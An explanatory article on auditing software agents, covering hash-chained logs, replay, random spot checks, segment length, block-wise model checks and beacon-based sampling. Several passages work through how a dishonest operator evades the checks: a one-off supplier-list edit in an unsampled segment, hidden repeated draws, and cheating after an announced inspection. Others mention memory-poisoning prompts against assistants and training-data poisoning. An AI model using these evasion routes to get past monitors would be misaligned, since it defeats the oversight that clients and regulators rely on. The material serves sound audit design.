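# Random spot checks of agent logs: detection, deterrence and how much to audit

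## Logs, replay and the cost of a full audit

In an accountability audit, an outsider checks afterwards whether a computer system behaved as its operator promised. The operator is the person or firm that runs the system and is responsible for it. The auditor might be a customer, a business partner or a regulator, and usually has no access to the operator's machine and no special reason to trust it. The technique comes from research on distributed systems, in which machines with different owners have to work together. File servers, peer-to-peer email and online games were among the early test cases. The technique matters more now that firms give work to software agents. These programs, today mostly built on language models, send messages, call other programs and spend money with little supervision.

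*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) divides an audit into two checks. The auditor first uses a tamper-evident log to establish which messages the machine sent and received. The auditor then replays the logged inputs on a correct copy of the software to test whether it could have sent the same messages.

### The log and its hashes

The log is a list to which the agent only ever adds. Each entry records one event, such as an order that arrived or a payment that went out. The design that the 2010 system borrowed appears in Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, where every entry has a sequence number s, a type t, some content c and a hash h. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same string. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the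 entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ s_i ‖ t_i ‖ H(c_i))

The sign ‖ stands for joining the pieces end to end, and the chain starts from a value that everybody knows. Now suppose that the second entry in a log records a payment of $9,000, and that the operator later changes it to $90. Leaving out the numbers and types, the chain runs:

```
original:  h2  = H(h1, "pay $9,000")    h3  = H(h2,  "receipt")
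altered:   h2* = H(h1, "pay $90")       h3* = H(h2*, "receipt")
```

The edit changes h2, which is an input to h3, so h3 and every later hash change too. An auditor who kept the original h3 can recompute the chain from the altered log, get a different value, h3*, and detect the edit without having seen the original entry.

This works only if the auditor, or someone else outside the operator's control, has kept h3. An operator who holds the only copy can rewrite the entry, recompute the hashes from there on and present a chain that passes verification. So the machine signs its latest hash and sequence number and gives the result to others. This signed hash, called a log commitment, fixes the contents of the log up to that entry. In PeerReview, a machine attaches a commitment to every message it sends and gets one back with every acknowledgement, so its correspondents collect its commitments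 through ordinary traffic. Each is 156 bytes. If the machine later fails to produce a log that leads to the signed hash, whoever holds the commitment can prove the tampering to a third party. The commitments also expose an operator who keeps two logs and shows a different one to each correspondent. The auditor takes the commitments with the lowest and highest sequence numbers, demands the entries that connect them, and checks that those entries produce the hashes in all the commitments in between. Only a single unbroken log will pass this check.

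Some recent agent software follows this pattern, but most tools do less. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system in which each log row stores the hash of the previous row. A checker recomputes the chain and reports the first break, and the operator can keep the latest hash in outside storage. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing products in June 2026 and found none that could show cryptographically whether someone had altered a stored trace.

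A hash chain can show that nobody changed the entries after they went in, but checking whether they were true and complete also takes a record kept by someone other than the operator. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness, the code that drives the model and calls its tools, was the only writer of the record. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified on all 28. On a separate set of runs, they compared the harness's record with a ledger kept outside it, which exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives a constructed example in which a mail gateway shows four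 outgoing emails, but the agent's signed log has only three and still passes every cryptographic test. For an agent that makes payments, the bank's statement could serve as the outside record.

According to Zhao, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and from August 2028 for products already under EU safety rules. Article 12 does not require cryptographic tamper evidence, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes, but a draft internet standard for agent logs includes hash chaining and optional signatures.

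### Replay on a reference copy

Once the auditor has a genuine log, they start a reference copy of the software from the same initial state, feed it the logged inputs in the logged order and compare its outputs with those in the log. This works only if the log contains everything the software could not compute itself, such as incoming messages, clock readings and the exact point in the execution at which each interrupt arrived. In the 2010 prototype, a virtual machine monitor (software that runs a whole operating system as a guest) recorded the log, so the program under audit needed no changes. Any discrepancy ends the replay and counts as a fault. The log and the commitments then serve as evidence, since anyone with the same reference copy can repeat the test.

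Haeberlen and colleagues tried replay audits on the multiplayer game Counter-Strike. They downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and found that a player had to install each one inside the virtual machine, where it would make the replay diverge. When they ran four of the cheats as a check, the cheaters failed their audits and the honest players passed.

Replay is harder with language models, because the same model often gives different output for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same input, gave 80 distinct answers, even though the settings ruled out random choice. The differences come from rounding. Computers make tiny errors when they add fractional numbers, and those errors depend on the order of addition, which changes with the other requests the processor is handling.

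One remedy is to force the calculations to run in a fixed order. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells verifiable model output, reports 10,000 runs that matched exactly on one type of processor, though none matched across two processor generations. The slowdown from exact matching has shrunk quickly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps outputs from depending on other requests and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two widely used serving engines. The alternative is to tolerate small differences. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the operator and the auditor share the random seed used to choose each token. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the auditor scores how far off the rest are. This method requires the model's weights,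 which an outside auditor of a proprietary model will not have unless the developer cooperates.

An audit should also replay the agent with the tool responses stored from the original run. If the agent looked up a price on Tuesday and the reference copy looks it up again on Friday, a different answer shows only that the price moved. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay with stored tool responses from rerunning the agent against live data. The audit should not reuse the model's stored responses, though, because the replay would then test the program around the model and could not show whether the model produced those responses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili built a replay mode that reuses the model's responses, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion in it, because the system did not yet feed back the stored tool responses.

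### What a full audit costs

The Counter-Strike experiments include a timed audit of a log from the machine that hosted the game. The log covered 2,216 seconds, including 1,987 seconds of play. Compressing and unpacking it took 48 seconds. Checking the signatures, the format of the entries and the acknowledgements took 6.9 seconds. Replay took 1,977 seconds, about 97% of the audit.

The gap comes from the work each task involves, not from the prototype. Verifying a chain means computing a few hashes and signatures per entry, whereas replay repeats every calculation the machine made, so it takes about as long as the original run (slightly less here, because replay skips idle time). An auditor can therefore check the whole log for tampering but needs to limit how much of it to replay.

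PeerReview shows the same burden on the machines that do the checking. In a test with four file servers, each server replayed the work of two others as well as doing its own, which cut the rate at which it could serve requests to about a third. Delaying the audits until quiet hours restored nearly all the speed during short bursts of requests, but it also delayed detection and did not reduce the total work.

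A language model writes its answer one token after another, but an auditor who already has the finished answer can feed it through the model in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is three to five times faster in practice. A full audit of the model's output might then cost between a fifth and a third of what producing it cost. That cost still grows with everything the agent does, and they recommend checking a random sample. They reason that misconfiguring the model, or swapping it for a cheaper one, affects nearly all of its output, so a small sample is enough to detect it. The argument is much weaker for a single dishonest payment among a thousand honest ones, which a small sample could easily miss.

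### Full audits, spot checks, suspicion and monitoring

A full audit replays the entire log. The 2010 design guarantees that a full audit will report a fault if the machine departed from the reference copy, and that no audit will report one otherwise.

A random spot check still protects the innocent, but it no longer guarantees that the auditor will find the guilty. The machine periodically records a snapshot of its state so that replay can start partway through the log. The stretch between two consecutive snapshots is a log segment, and the auditor replays some segments chosen at random. The probability that any given segment is chosen is the audit rate, p. The auditor can detect a fault only if it shows in one of the chosen segments.

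Suspicion can also start an audit. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that an auditor who sees an odd result begin with the latest segment and work backwards. In PeerReview, the checking machines may wait until the quality of service drops, but detection isn't guaranteed while they wait. Waiting saves work where violations leave visible damage, but it does little to catch a payment to the wrong supplier that looks like every other payment. EigenAI combines random checks with audits prompted by suspicion. In a "light audit", a few randomly chosen machines rerun a result but can't impose a penalty. If they find a mismatch, or if somebody disputes a result, a larger committee reruns it in a "full challenge", and the operator can lose money it has posted as a guarantee.

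Live monitoring checks an agent's actions while it is still working, in order to raise an alarm or stop an action in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that firms deploying agents set up alerts on their audit data for this purpose. Replay can also run live. In the Counter-Strike tests, it fell behind by four seconds for every minute of play, and slowing the game by 5% let it keep up. But replay detects a cheat only after it has happened. To hold back a payment, a monitor has to decide before the money leaves, using the steps recorded so far and a test that is fast enough.

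### A purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a firm operates a purchasing agent that writes 1,000 log segments a day, each containing one payment. The payments range from $20 for stationery to $100,000 for machinery. Replaying a segment costs the auditor $2. The firm has posted a $10,000 deposit, which it stands to lose if the auditor proves a violation. A violation is a logged action that departs from what the agent was required to do, such as a payment to a supplier the client never approved.

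Replaying every segment costs $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. At an audit rate of 5%, the auditor draws about 50 segments and spends about $100 a day. Each segment costs $2 to replay, which is a tenth of the smallest payment and a fifty-thousandth of the largest. The deposit is 500 times the smallest payment but only a tenth of the largest.

On a typical day, then, about 950 payments are not replayed. The auditor needs to know how likely the sample is to contain a violation if the agent commits one, or if it commits fifty, and whether an operator who knows those odds and has $10,000 to lose would still gain by cheating. If a $100,000 payment costs no more to replay than a $20 one, the auditor must also decide how much more often to draw it.

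## What replaying one segment shows and what it misses

An auditor who replays one log segment learns whether the machine got correctly from one snapshot to the next, but not whether it started in the right state. An operator can exploit this.

### The steps of a spot check

A snapshot must hold everything the software will use later. For the purchasing agent, that means its files and running programs, the conversation so far and the list of suppliers the client has approved. In the design of Haeberlen and colleagues, the virtual machine monitor also keeps a hash tree over this state. A hash tree divides the state into small pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results together, usually in pairs, until a single top hash remains. The monitor writes this top hash into the log after every snapshot, so the log commitments fix the machine's state as well as its messages.

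Suppose the auditor draws segment 400, which runs from snapshot 399 to snapshot 400.

1. They download the segment and check its hash chain against the log commitments they have collected.
2. They download snapshot 399, recompute its hash tree and compare the top hash with the one in the log.
3. They load the snapshot into the reference copy and feed it the logged inputs.
4. They compare every output with the log.
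5. They take a snapshot of the reference copy at the end and compare its top hash with the logged hash of snapshot 400.

The tree lets the auditor fetch only the pieces of the snapshot that the replay uses. If the snapshot has a million pieces, verifying one of them takes about 20 hashes. The tree also lets the auditor give evidence to a third party without revealing pieces that the replay doesn't need, such as the client's other contracts.

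With a language model, the end states will match exactly only if the reference copy receives the same model responses as the original. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each response under a hash of the full request and, during replay, returns it only if the new request has the same hash. A changed instruction or memory file in the prompt therefore produces a miss. By default the system then calls the model again, which suits a developer testing a new prompt, but an auditor should treat the miss as a failed replay. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, also replays stored responses and passes a run only if every deterministic field matches. The auditor still has to check separately that the model produced the stored responses.

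### A supplier list altered once

The hash comparison in step 2 proves that snapshot 399 is the state the machine recorded, but not that the machine should have been in that state. A full audit avoids this problem because it starts from the original software, and each verified segment supports the starting state of the next. A spot check replays only one segment, so it has to accept that segment's starting state on trust. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that an incorrect step in an unchecked segment can therefore change the state permanently in a way that no check of later segments will reveal.

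Suppose the purchasing agent's client has approved 40 suppliers. During segment 400, the operator directly edits the agent's memory to add a 41st, Northgate, a shell company the operator owns. The agent makes its usual payment in that segment, to a genuine supplier. Over the rest of the day, starting with segment 401, it pays Northgate 50 times.

| Segment replayed | List at the start | What happens in the replay | Result |
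|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | 40 suppliers | The reference copy makes the same payment and ends with 40 suppliers | Pass |
| 400 | 40 suppliers | The payment matches, but the reference copy ends with 40 suppliers and the logged snapshot has 41 | Fail |
| 401 | 41 suppliers | The reference copy finds Northgate on the list and pays it | Pass |
| Any later segment | 41 suppliers | The reference copy makes the same payment as the agent | Pass |

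Only segment 400 fails, and only at step 5. An auditor who skipped that step could replay all 1,000 segments, each from its own snapshot, and find nothing wrong.

At an audit rate of 5%, the auditor has a 5% chance of drawing segment 400. If the operator had left the list alone and got the same money by making the agent pay Northgate 50 times in breach of it, each payment would have failed its replay, and the auditor would have had about a 92% chance of catching at least one at the same audit rate. If the auditor draws only from the new day's log the next day, the chance of detection falls to zero, because the payments to Northgate continue but the one segment that could expose them is no longer in the draw.

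Even replaying segment 400 would reveal no fault if the change had come through a logged input. Haeberlen and colleagues count any behaviour as correct if some input could make the reference copy produce it, and an auditor can't verify inputs that didn't arrive over the network. In Counter-Strike, a cheat could aim the player's weapon by sending false signals through the USB port. The purchasing agent's operator could likewise type in Northgate at the keyboard. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards that sign each keystroke, but for a supplier list it would be simpler for the software to accept a change only with the client's signature.

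A language-model agent can also pick up a lasting change from text it reads. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found about 50 prompts from 31 companies designed to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source, often through a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Microsoft says the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. If one succeeds, a reference copy that reads the same text may well store the same note, in which case the replay will pass. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that outside text rarely got an agent to overwrite its own trusted files, but that text already in those files could influence the agent's behaviour and persist from one session to the next. An operator who can edit the files can add such text directly, without tricking the agent.

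A snapshot of an agent's local environment leaves out whatever a remote service holds, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian*. If the supplier list is in an outside database, the agent's log contains only the database's answers, and the replay will pass whether or not those answers were altered. To check them, the auditor needs the database's own records.

### Checking the segments that change the state

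Haeberlen and colleagues suggest adding to the random sample any segments where a fault is likely to have a long-term effect. Their examples are start-up, authentication and cryptographic key generation. For the purchasing agent, the obvious candidates are the segments where the supplier list changes, but the auditor can't rely on the operator to point them out.

If the list always occupies the same branch of the hash tree, the auditor can request that branch's hash at all 1,000 snapshots and replay every segment across which the hash changes. Comparing 1,000 hashes takes almost no computation next to replay, and it would lead the auditor directly to segment 400. Comparing the list in the latest snapshot with the client's own copy takes even less. That test works only where somebody outside knows what the state should be, and nobody has an independent copy of an agent's notes to itself or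 of its summary of a long conversation.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes creating an audit record whenever the harness shortens a long conversation, merges memories or rolls back to an earlier state. Each record should support a specific check, but some of these checks are uncertain. For example, testing whether the client's restrictions are still in the shortened conversation takes another call to a model, and nobody has yet measured what this costs or how many real failures it finds. An auditor may therefore know which segments matter but have no reliable test for them.

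Working backwards from a suspicious result also leads to the edit, but it can be slow. If the client questions a payment to Northgate in segment 900, the auditor replays 900, then 899, and so on down to 400, where the replay fails. That takes 501 replays and costs $1,002. An auditor who already suspects the list can instead look for Northgate in a snapshot halfway back, then keep halving the remaining stretch. This finds the change in about ten lookups and leaves one segment to replay. Both methods work only if the operator kept the old snapshots. Replaying backwards is still useful when the auditor knows that something is wrong but not which part of the state to look at.

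Haeberlen and colleagues say spot checks work best when faults tend to recur and each does limited harm, when the software often restarts from a clean state, or when the risk of detection is enough to deter violators. The supplier-list edit doesn't meet the first condition, because it happens once and its effect lasts as long as the list does. If the agent reloaded a client-signed list every morning, the edit would last a day at most. Without such a reset or extra checks on the list, the auditor can rely only on deterrence, with a 5% chance of detection.

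### How long a segment should be

Haeberlen and colleagues could already audit a whole game, so they measured the overhead of partial audits on a database server instead. They ran MySQL in one virtual machine and a standard benchmark client in another for 75 minutes, taking a snapshot every five minutes. Each snapshot took about five seconds to record. The disk part contained only what had changed since the last snapshot and was between 1.9 and 91 MB. The memory part was about 530 MB each time, because the software copied the machine's entire memory.

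They then audited every possible chunk of 1, 3, 5, 9 or 12 consecutive segments, except those at the start of the log, which need no snapshot and contain less activity. The work rose roughly in proportion to the length of the chunk, plus a fixed amount per chunk for transferring the snapshots and decompressing data. Auditing five segments scattered through the log therefore requires five memory snapshots, about 2.7 GB in all, instead of the one needed for five consecutive segments.

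A simple formula separates the costs that depend on segment length from those that don't. Let T be the hours the agent runs, s the length of a segment in hours, and p the audit rate. Recording and storing one snapshot costs c, fetching and unpacking the data for one sampled segment costs F, and replaying an hour of the log costs r. Then, on average:

total cost = (T/s) × (c + pF) + pTr

The last term, the cost of the replay itself, doesn't contain s, so replaying 5% of a day costs the same in long segments as in short ones. Halving the segment length doubles the other terms. The operator pays c for every snapshot, while the auditor pays F only for the segments they draw, so at an audit rate of 5%, adding $1 to c costs as much as adding $20 to F. In the MySQL experiment, one-minute segments would have required about 75 snapshots instead of 15. The memory copies would have grown from 8 GB to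 40 GB, and the time spent recording from under 2% of the run to about 8%.

In return, short segments make it harder for several violations to hide in one place. Suppose the $2 cost of checking a payment is made up of $0.50 to fetch the snapshot and $1.50 to run the replay. If the agent put ten payments in each segment, a segment would cost $15.50 to check, and a 5% audit would cost $77.50 a day instead of $100. But 50 dishonest payments in a row could then fit into five segments, and the chance of catching any of them would fall from about 92% to about 23%. The chance of catching a single dishonest payment would still be 5%. An auditor who replays neighbouring segments to save on downloads is also more likely to miss a run of dishonest payments.

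Short segments also let an auditor replay one sensitive action without the hour around it, and a failed replay narrows the fault to a smaller stretch of the log. They allow smaller samples too. With only 15 segments in total, an auditor can't draw a 5% sample, because one segment is 6.7%.

Snapshots also need far fewer computing resources than they did in 2010. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured agents that repair software and found that an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. Their system saves only the changes, which takes 10.83 milliseconds of work per snapshot, done while the agent waits for the model. Three systems that snapshot the whole virtual machine took between 0.57 and 1.31 seconds. Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call, and the agent's tasks took 1% to 3% longer. Both teams wanted agents to be able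 to undo mistakes, so an audit would also have to hash and store the snapshots. Even so, one segment per payment now looks practical for an agent like the purchasing agent.

### Auditing a model in blocks

The choice of segment length comes up again when a client pays a cloud provider to train or run a model whose weights the client isn't allowed to see. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE for this case. The provider's own hardware does the recomputation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with and that can prove to the client which code it ran. The client receives the result of the check but not the weights. However, the machines Jin and colleagues used had only 16 GB of protected memory, far too little to retrain a large model in one piece.

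They therefore divide the work into blocks. A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, and training adjusts the weights over many small steps. One block might cover four layers over eight steps. The provider stores the values that cross the edges of each block. These are the data and error signals that pass between neighbouring layers at every step, and the weights and other training state at the start and end of each group of steps. The provider also sends hashes of these values to the client before it knows which blocks the client will check. To check a block, the protected environment loads the stored values, verifies their hashes, recomputes the block and accepts it if the recomputed and stored results differ by less than a set tolerance.

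These are the costs that Jin and colleagues report for training two language models on 2,048 samples:

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
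| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

When the same models answered requests, the recording increased response time by 4% to 15% and took up about 1 to 4 MB per request.

The checks are slow. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the Llama run breaks into at least 128 blocks. Checking them all one after another would take about 1.7 hours, though the training itself took 76 seconds. The blocks can be checked independently, so the provider can run many checks at once, but a client will normally want only a sample. If storage grows in proportion to the training data, a run of 100,000 samples with these blocks would also need about 7 TB.

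At the same sampling rate, smaller blocks make it easier to detect tampering that spans many layers, because the tampering touches more blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider swaps out all the layers of the Llama model at one step, a client who checks 20% of the blocks has an 87.3% chance of detecting it with four-layer blocks and a 98.0% chance with two-layer blocks. But two-layer blocks have about twice as many edges, and the provider has to hash and store the values at every edge for every step. Smaller blocks don't help when a provider alters a single layer at a single step, because that touches only one block at either size.

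Longer blocks also make the comparison less precise, because rounding errors build up during the recomputation. When Jin and colleagues checked a model's answers in a common 16-bit number format, the errors were often about as large as the smallest changes that could alter an answer, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. A 32-bit format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and Jin and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for checking answers. The 16-bit format was good enough for checking training, because harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding error from a single block. But each check starts from the recorded weights, so a provider might be able to add a small change within the tolerance in every block and let the changes build up.

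A corrupted block that is not sampled causes the same problem as the altered supplier list. Jin and colleagues accept that its hashes become the trusted starting point for the blocks around it, but argue that any new tampering elsewhere would still be detected. That is true, but the next block starts from the corrupted block's final weights, so the finished model may still be corrupted even if every later block passes.

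As with the supplier list, the client can concentrate its checks on the places where the damage has to enter. If the provider poisons 10% of the training samples, the tampering has to show up in the blocks that take in the data. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 20% of all blocks at random would have a 35.9% chance of detecting it. Sampling at a rate of 10%, all of it from the input blocks, raises that chance to 97.8%.

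## Fixing the log before the sample is drawn

An auditor who randomly checks 5% of the purchasing agent's payments has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 dishonest ones. That figure holds only if the operator can't influence which payments are selected and doesn't learn the selection while there is still time to act on it.

Suppose the auditor emails the operator a list of 50 segment numbers at five o'clock and collects the log at six. On average, two or three of the dishonest payments will be on the list. If nobody outside holds a log commitment for that day, the operator has an hour to replace those segments with honest-looking ones and recompute the hashes. The operator can leave the other 47 or so dishonest payments in the log.

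An operator who draws the sample can defeat a spot check without editing the log. Under Ohio's recount law, as Salon (2007) described it, each county had to count a random 3% of its ballots by hand, and repeated mismatches with the machine tally led to a hand count of every ballot. A prosecutor argued that workers in Cuyahoga County met behind closed doors three days before the public recount of 2004 and picked ballots they knew would match. In January 2007 a jury convicted two of them. According to The Vindicator's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004*, the prosecutor said they wanted to avoid the longer and more expensive full count, and did not claim that they had changed the election result. After the verdict, the records at Election Law @ Moritz list a motion for a new trial, appeals that the court dismissed as moot, and a news report of probation that November.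 An operator with no fraud to hide may therefore pick an easy sample just to avoid a full audit.

The auditor could draw the sample in private instead. A private draw is good enough for a client who only wants to satisfy itself, provided the draw happens after the log commitment is received. It is less useful to a court deciding whether the operator forfeits its $10,000 deposit, because the court can't tell whether the auditor drew at random, took a bribe to choose harmless segments, or deliberately chose suspicious ones.

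### Commit, then sample

The usual remedy is to fix the log first and let public randomness choose the sample afterwards. For the purchasing agent, the procedure at the end of each day would be:

1. The operator hashes each of the 1,000 segments and signs the list of hashes, which serves as the day's log commitment.
2. The operator registers the log commitment with somebody outside its control, who records the time.
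3. Everyone waits for a random value that does not exist yet and that neither side can influence.
4. A formula agreed in advance turns that value into 50 segment numbers.
5. The operator hands over those segments, and the auditor checks each one against its registered hash and replays it.
6. A segment that the operator can't or won't produce counts as a failure.

Without the last step, the operator could simply "lose" every dishonest segment that came up in the draw.

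The procedure has a history in grid computing, where a supervisor splits a huge calculation among other people's computers. Du, Jia and colleagues (2004), in *Uncheatable grid computing*, asked how the supervisor can tell whether a participant did all of its share. A later poster by Murugesan and Du, *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, gives the example of a participant who is paid $200 to test 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together and report the best 100. A participant who tested only half could still send back a plausible list.

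In their scheme, the participant builds a hash tree over all its results and sends the supervisor only the top hash. The supervisor then names the results to check. Suppose there are eight results and the first two are 3 and 8. To open the second result, the participant sends the 8, its neighbour 3, the hash of the next pair and the hash of the last four results. The supervisor combines these, compares the outcome with the top hash, and redoes the calculation that should have given 8. A participant who skipped that calculation can do it now, but the correct answer won't produce the top hash it has already sent. For one docking program with 10 billion scores and a sample of 1,000, the tree cut the data sent from 20 GB to 0.53 MB, and the supervisor repeated only one calculation in ten million.

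The wait in step 3 is needed because the random value used to draw the sample has to come from outside the operator's control, after the log commitment is registered. If the sample were computed from the commitment itself, the operator could compute it before registration. If it didn't like the result, it could change a trivial detail of the log, which changes the hash, and try again. At an audit rate of 5%, roughly one sample in 13 misses all 50 dishonest payments, so the operator would need about 13 attempts on average, each taking a fraction of a second.

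### Servers, a beacon and a two-round delay

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, turned this procedure into a working protocol called NoCherry. They designed it for private AI benchmarks, whose owners keep the test questions secret so that they don't end up in training data, while outsiders want evidence that the questions are good. An operator that doesn't want to show an auditor its whole log has much the same problem.

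Before hashing an item, the owner adds a salt, a secret random string that is different for each item. Without salts, anybody who saw the list of hashes could guess a payment, such as "$20 to the stationery supplier", hash it, look for a match, and learn what was in segments the auditor never opened.

The owner sends the signed list to several servers run by independent organisations. The servers receive only hashes. Each server records the arrival time, waits for the random value, computes the sample and signs a receipt. Anyone with the receipts and the opened items can later verify the whole draw offline.

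The random value comes from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value on a fixed schedule. NoCherry uses drand, which is run jointly by a group of organisations and publishes a value every three seconds. No member can predict or steer the next value unless a threshold number of them collude, and each round has only one valid value, which anyone can verify. Ethereum's RANDAO, another public source of randomness, is unsuitable because the participants who propose the last blocks of each period can bias it.

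The operator writes the current beacon round, a, into the list before signing it, and every server must use the value from round a + 2. If round a comes out at 12:00:00 and the operator signs one second later, round a + 1 comes out at 12:00:03, which may be too soon for the list to reach every server. Round a + 2 comes out at 12:00:06, and servers stop accepting the list one second before that in case their clocks are slightly wrong. The operator therefore has four seconds to get the list to every server. A server that receives it too late must reject it and may not switch to another round.

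Under a simpler rule, where each server uses the next round after the list arrives, a list that reached one server just before 12:00:03 and another just after would get two different samples, and the operator could keep the one it preferred. Karamuk and colleagues tested that rule on three servers, with artificial delays of up to three seconds between the first and last arrival. The servers disagreed on the round in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of those they also chose different samples. With the fixed round, the servers never disagreed in 807 accepted submissions.

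Fixing the round makes some honest submissions fail. When the sender's software calculated the current round from its own clock, 14 of 140 trials did not complete at all three servers, always because the artificial delay was 2.5 seconds or more. A later round would leave more time, and a daily audit of payments can easily wait a minute. The computing costs are negligible next to $100 of replay. The list takes about 67 bytes per item, or 67 KB for the purchasing agent's day, and a laptop prepared a list of 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds.

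### Drawing again until the sample is clean

The beacon stops an operator from predicting the sample, but the operator can still register many versions of the same log, with different salts or with the segments in a different order. Each version has a different hash and so gets a different sample. The operator can then show the auditor only the version whose sample contains no problems.

If one draw catches the operator with probability P, then g hidden draws catch it only if every one of them does, which has probability P^g. Karamuk and colleagues work this out for 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample:

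- one draw: P = 0.65, so the operator escapes with probability 0.35
- five draws: 0.65^5 ≈ 0.12, so the operator escapes with probability 0.88

A larger sample is a poor defence. If the auditor doubled it to 20%, an operator with five hidden draws would still escape with probability 0.43, which is higher than its chance with a single draw at 10%. A large number of bad items doesn't guarantee detection either. With 50 of them and a 10% sample, the chance of escape is only 0.0045 for one draw and 0.022 for five, but the same formula gives 0.36 for 100 draws and 0.99 for 1,000. The operator could register all 1,000 versions for the same beacon round.

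NoCherry allows only one list per name. A name consists of the owner's signing key, the title of a series and a number within it, such as "purchasing agent, day 214". The auditor decides in advance which name it will accept and which servers must have signed. An honest server refuses a second list under a name it has already registered, so only one version can collect the full set of receipts, even if all the other servers help the operator. If the operator sends one version to some honest servers and another to the rest, neither will get the full set.

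A more patient operator could register one list, look at the sample when the beacon value comes out, and abandon the list if the sample is bad. It could then tell the auditor that a server failed to respond and ask to try again under a new name. The auditor couldn't dismiss this excuse, because some honest submissions do fail. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor ask every required server what it holds under the agreed name. If any server has a list with the operator's signature, the audit uses that list, and the operator fails if it can't produce all the receipts and the chosen items. The auditor accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has anything under the old one. An honest operator whose list reached only two of three required servers would also fail, which is another reason to allow more time.

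None of this works if the operator can come back under a new identity, since anyone can freely create signing keys. A benchmark can deal with this by admitting one invited participant per institution. The purchasing agent's case is easier because the contract can specify the key and require exactly one log per day, named by its date.

### Missing payments and dishonest servers

A fair sample of the registered segments can't reveal a payment that was never logged. Karamuk and colleagues leave such omissions to other checks, just as election audits separately verify that the pile of ballots is complete. For the purchasing agent, that check is comparing the log with the bank statement, which takes far less work than replay and can cover every payment before the sample is drawn.

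An operator can also do the opposite and register a hash with no segment behind it, but this fails once the draw picks that hash, because the operator has no segment to reveal. Registration prevents only later changes to the log. An operator who registers at midnight can rewrite the morning's entries until then, unless the agent's correspondents already hold log commitments from earlier in the day.

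The protocol also depends on at least one required server putting the true time on its receipts. If all of them collude with the operator, they can wait for the beacon value, help the operator prepare a list whose sample is clean, and backdate their receipts. Writing round a into the list doesn't prevent this, because the schedule is public and anyone can write an old round number. An outside timestamping service could prove that the list existed before the draw, but NoCherry doesn't use one yet. In the meantime, a client could run one of the required servers itself to be sure that at least one gives the true time, though a court that suspected the client of helping the operator would want a server run by somebody else.

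### Checks while the agent is still running

An auditor who waits until midnight finds a dishonest payment from that morning many hours late, so the auditor may want to start checking while the agent is still working. But the operator can then watch the checks and learn from them.

The clearest case is an auditor with a fixed number of checks. Suppose it can make one check in ten days, and that an operator gains G by cheating once undetected but loses 9G if caught. If the auditor waits until the ten days are over and then picks one at random to check, an operator who cheated once has an expected gain of 0.9 × G − 0.1 × 9G = 0. Now suppose the auditor still picks the day at random but makes the check on the day itself, where the operator can see it. The operator can behave until the check has happened and then cheat once without risk. It loses its opportunity only if the check falls on the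 last day, so its expected gain is 0.9G.

The auditor can do better by making the last day the most likely one for the check. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of this problem, in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits and the inspector can detect a violation only while it is happening. For one visit in ten days, the formulas give a chance of 1/19 for each of the first nine days and 10/19 for the last. An operator who waits for the visit still makes 9/19 of G on average, or about 47%, again at no risk. An inspector of nuclear material may have to accept this, but a log preserves the evidence, so its auditor can usually check later.

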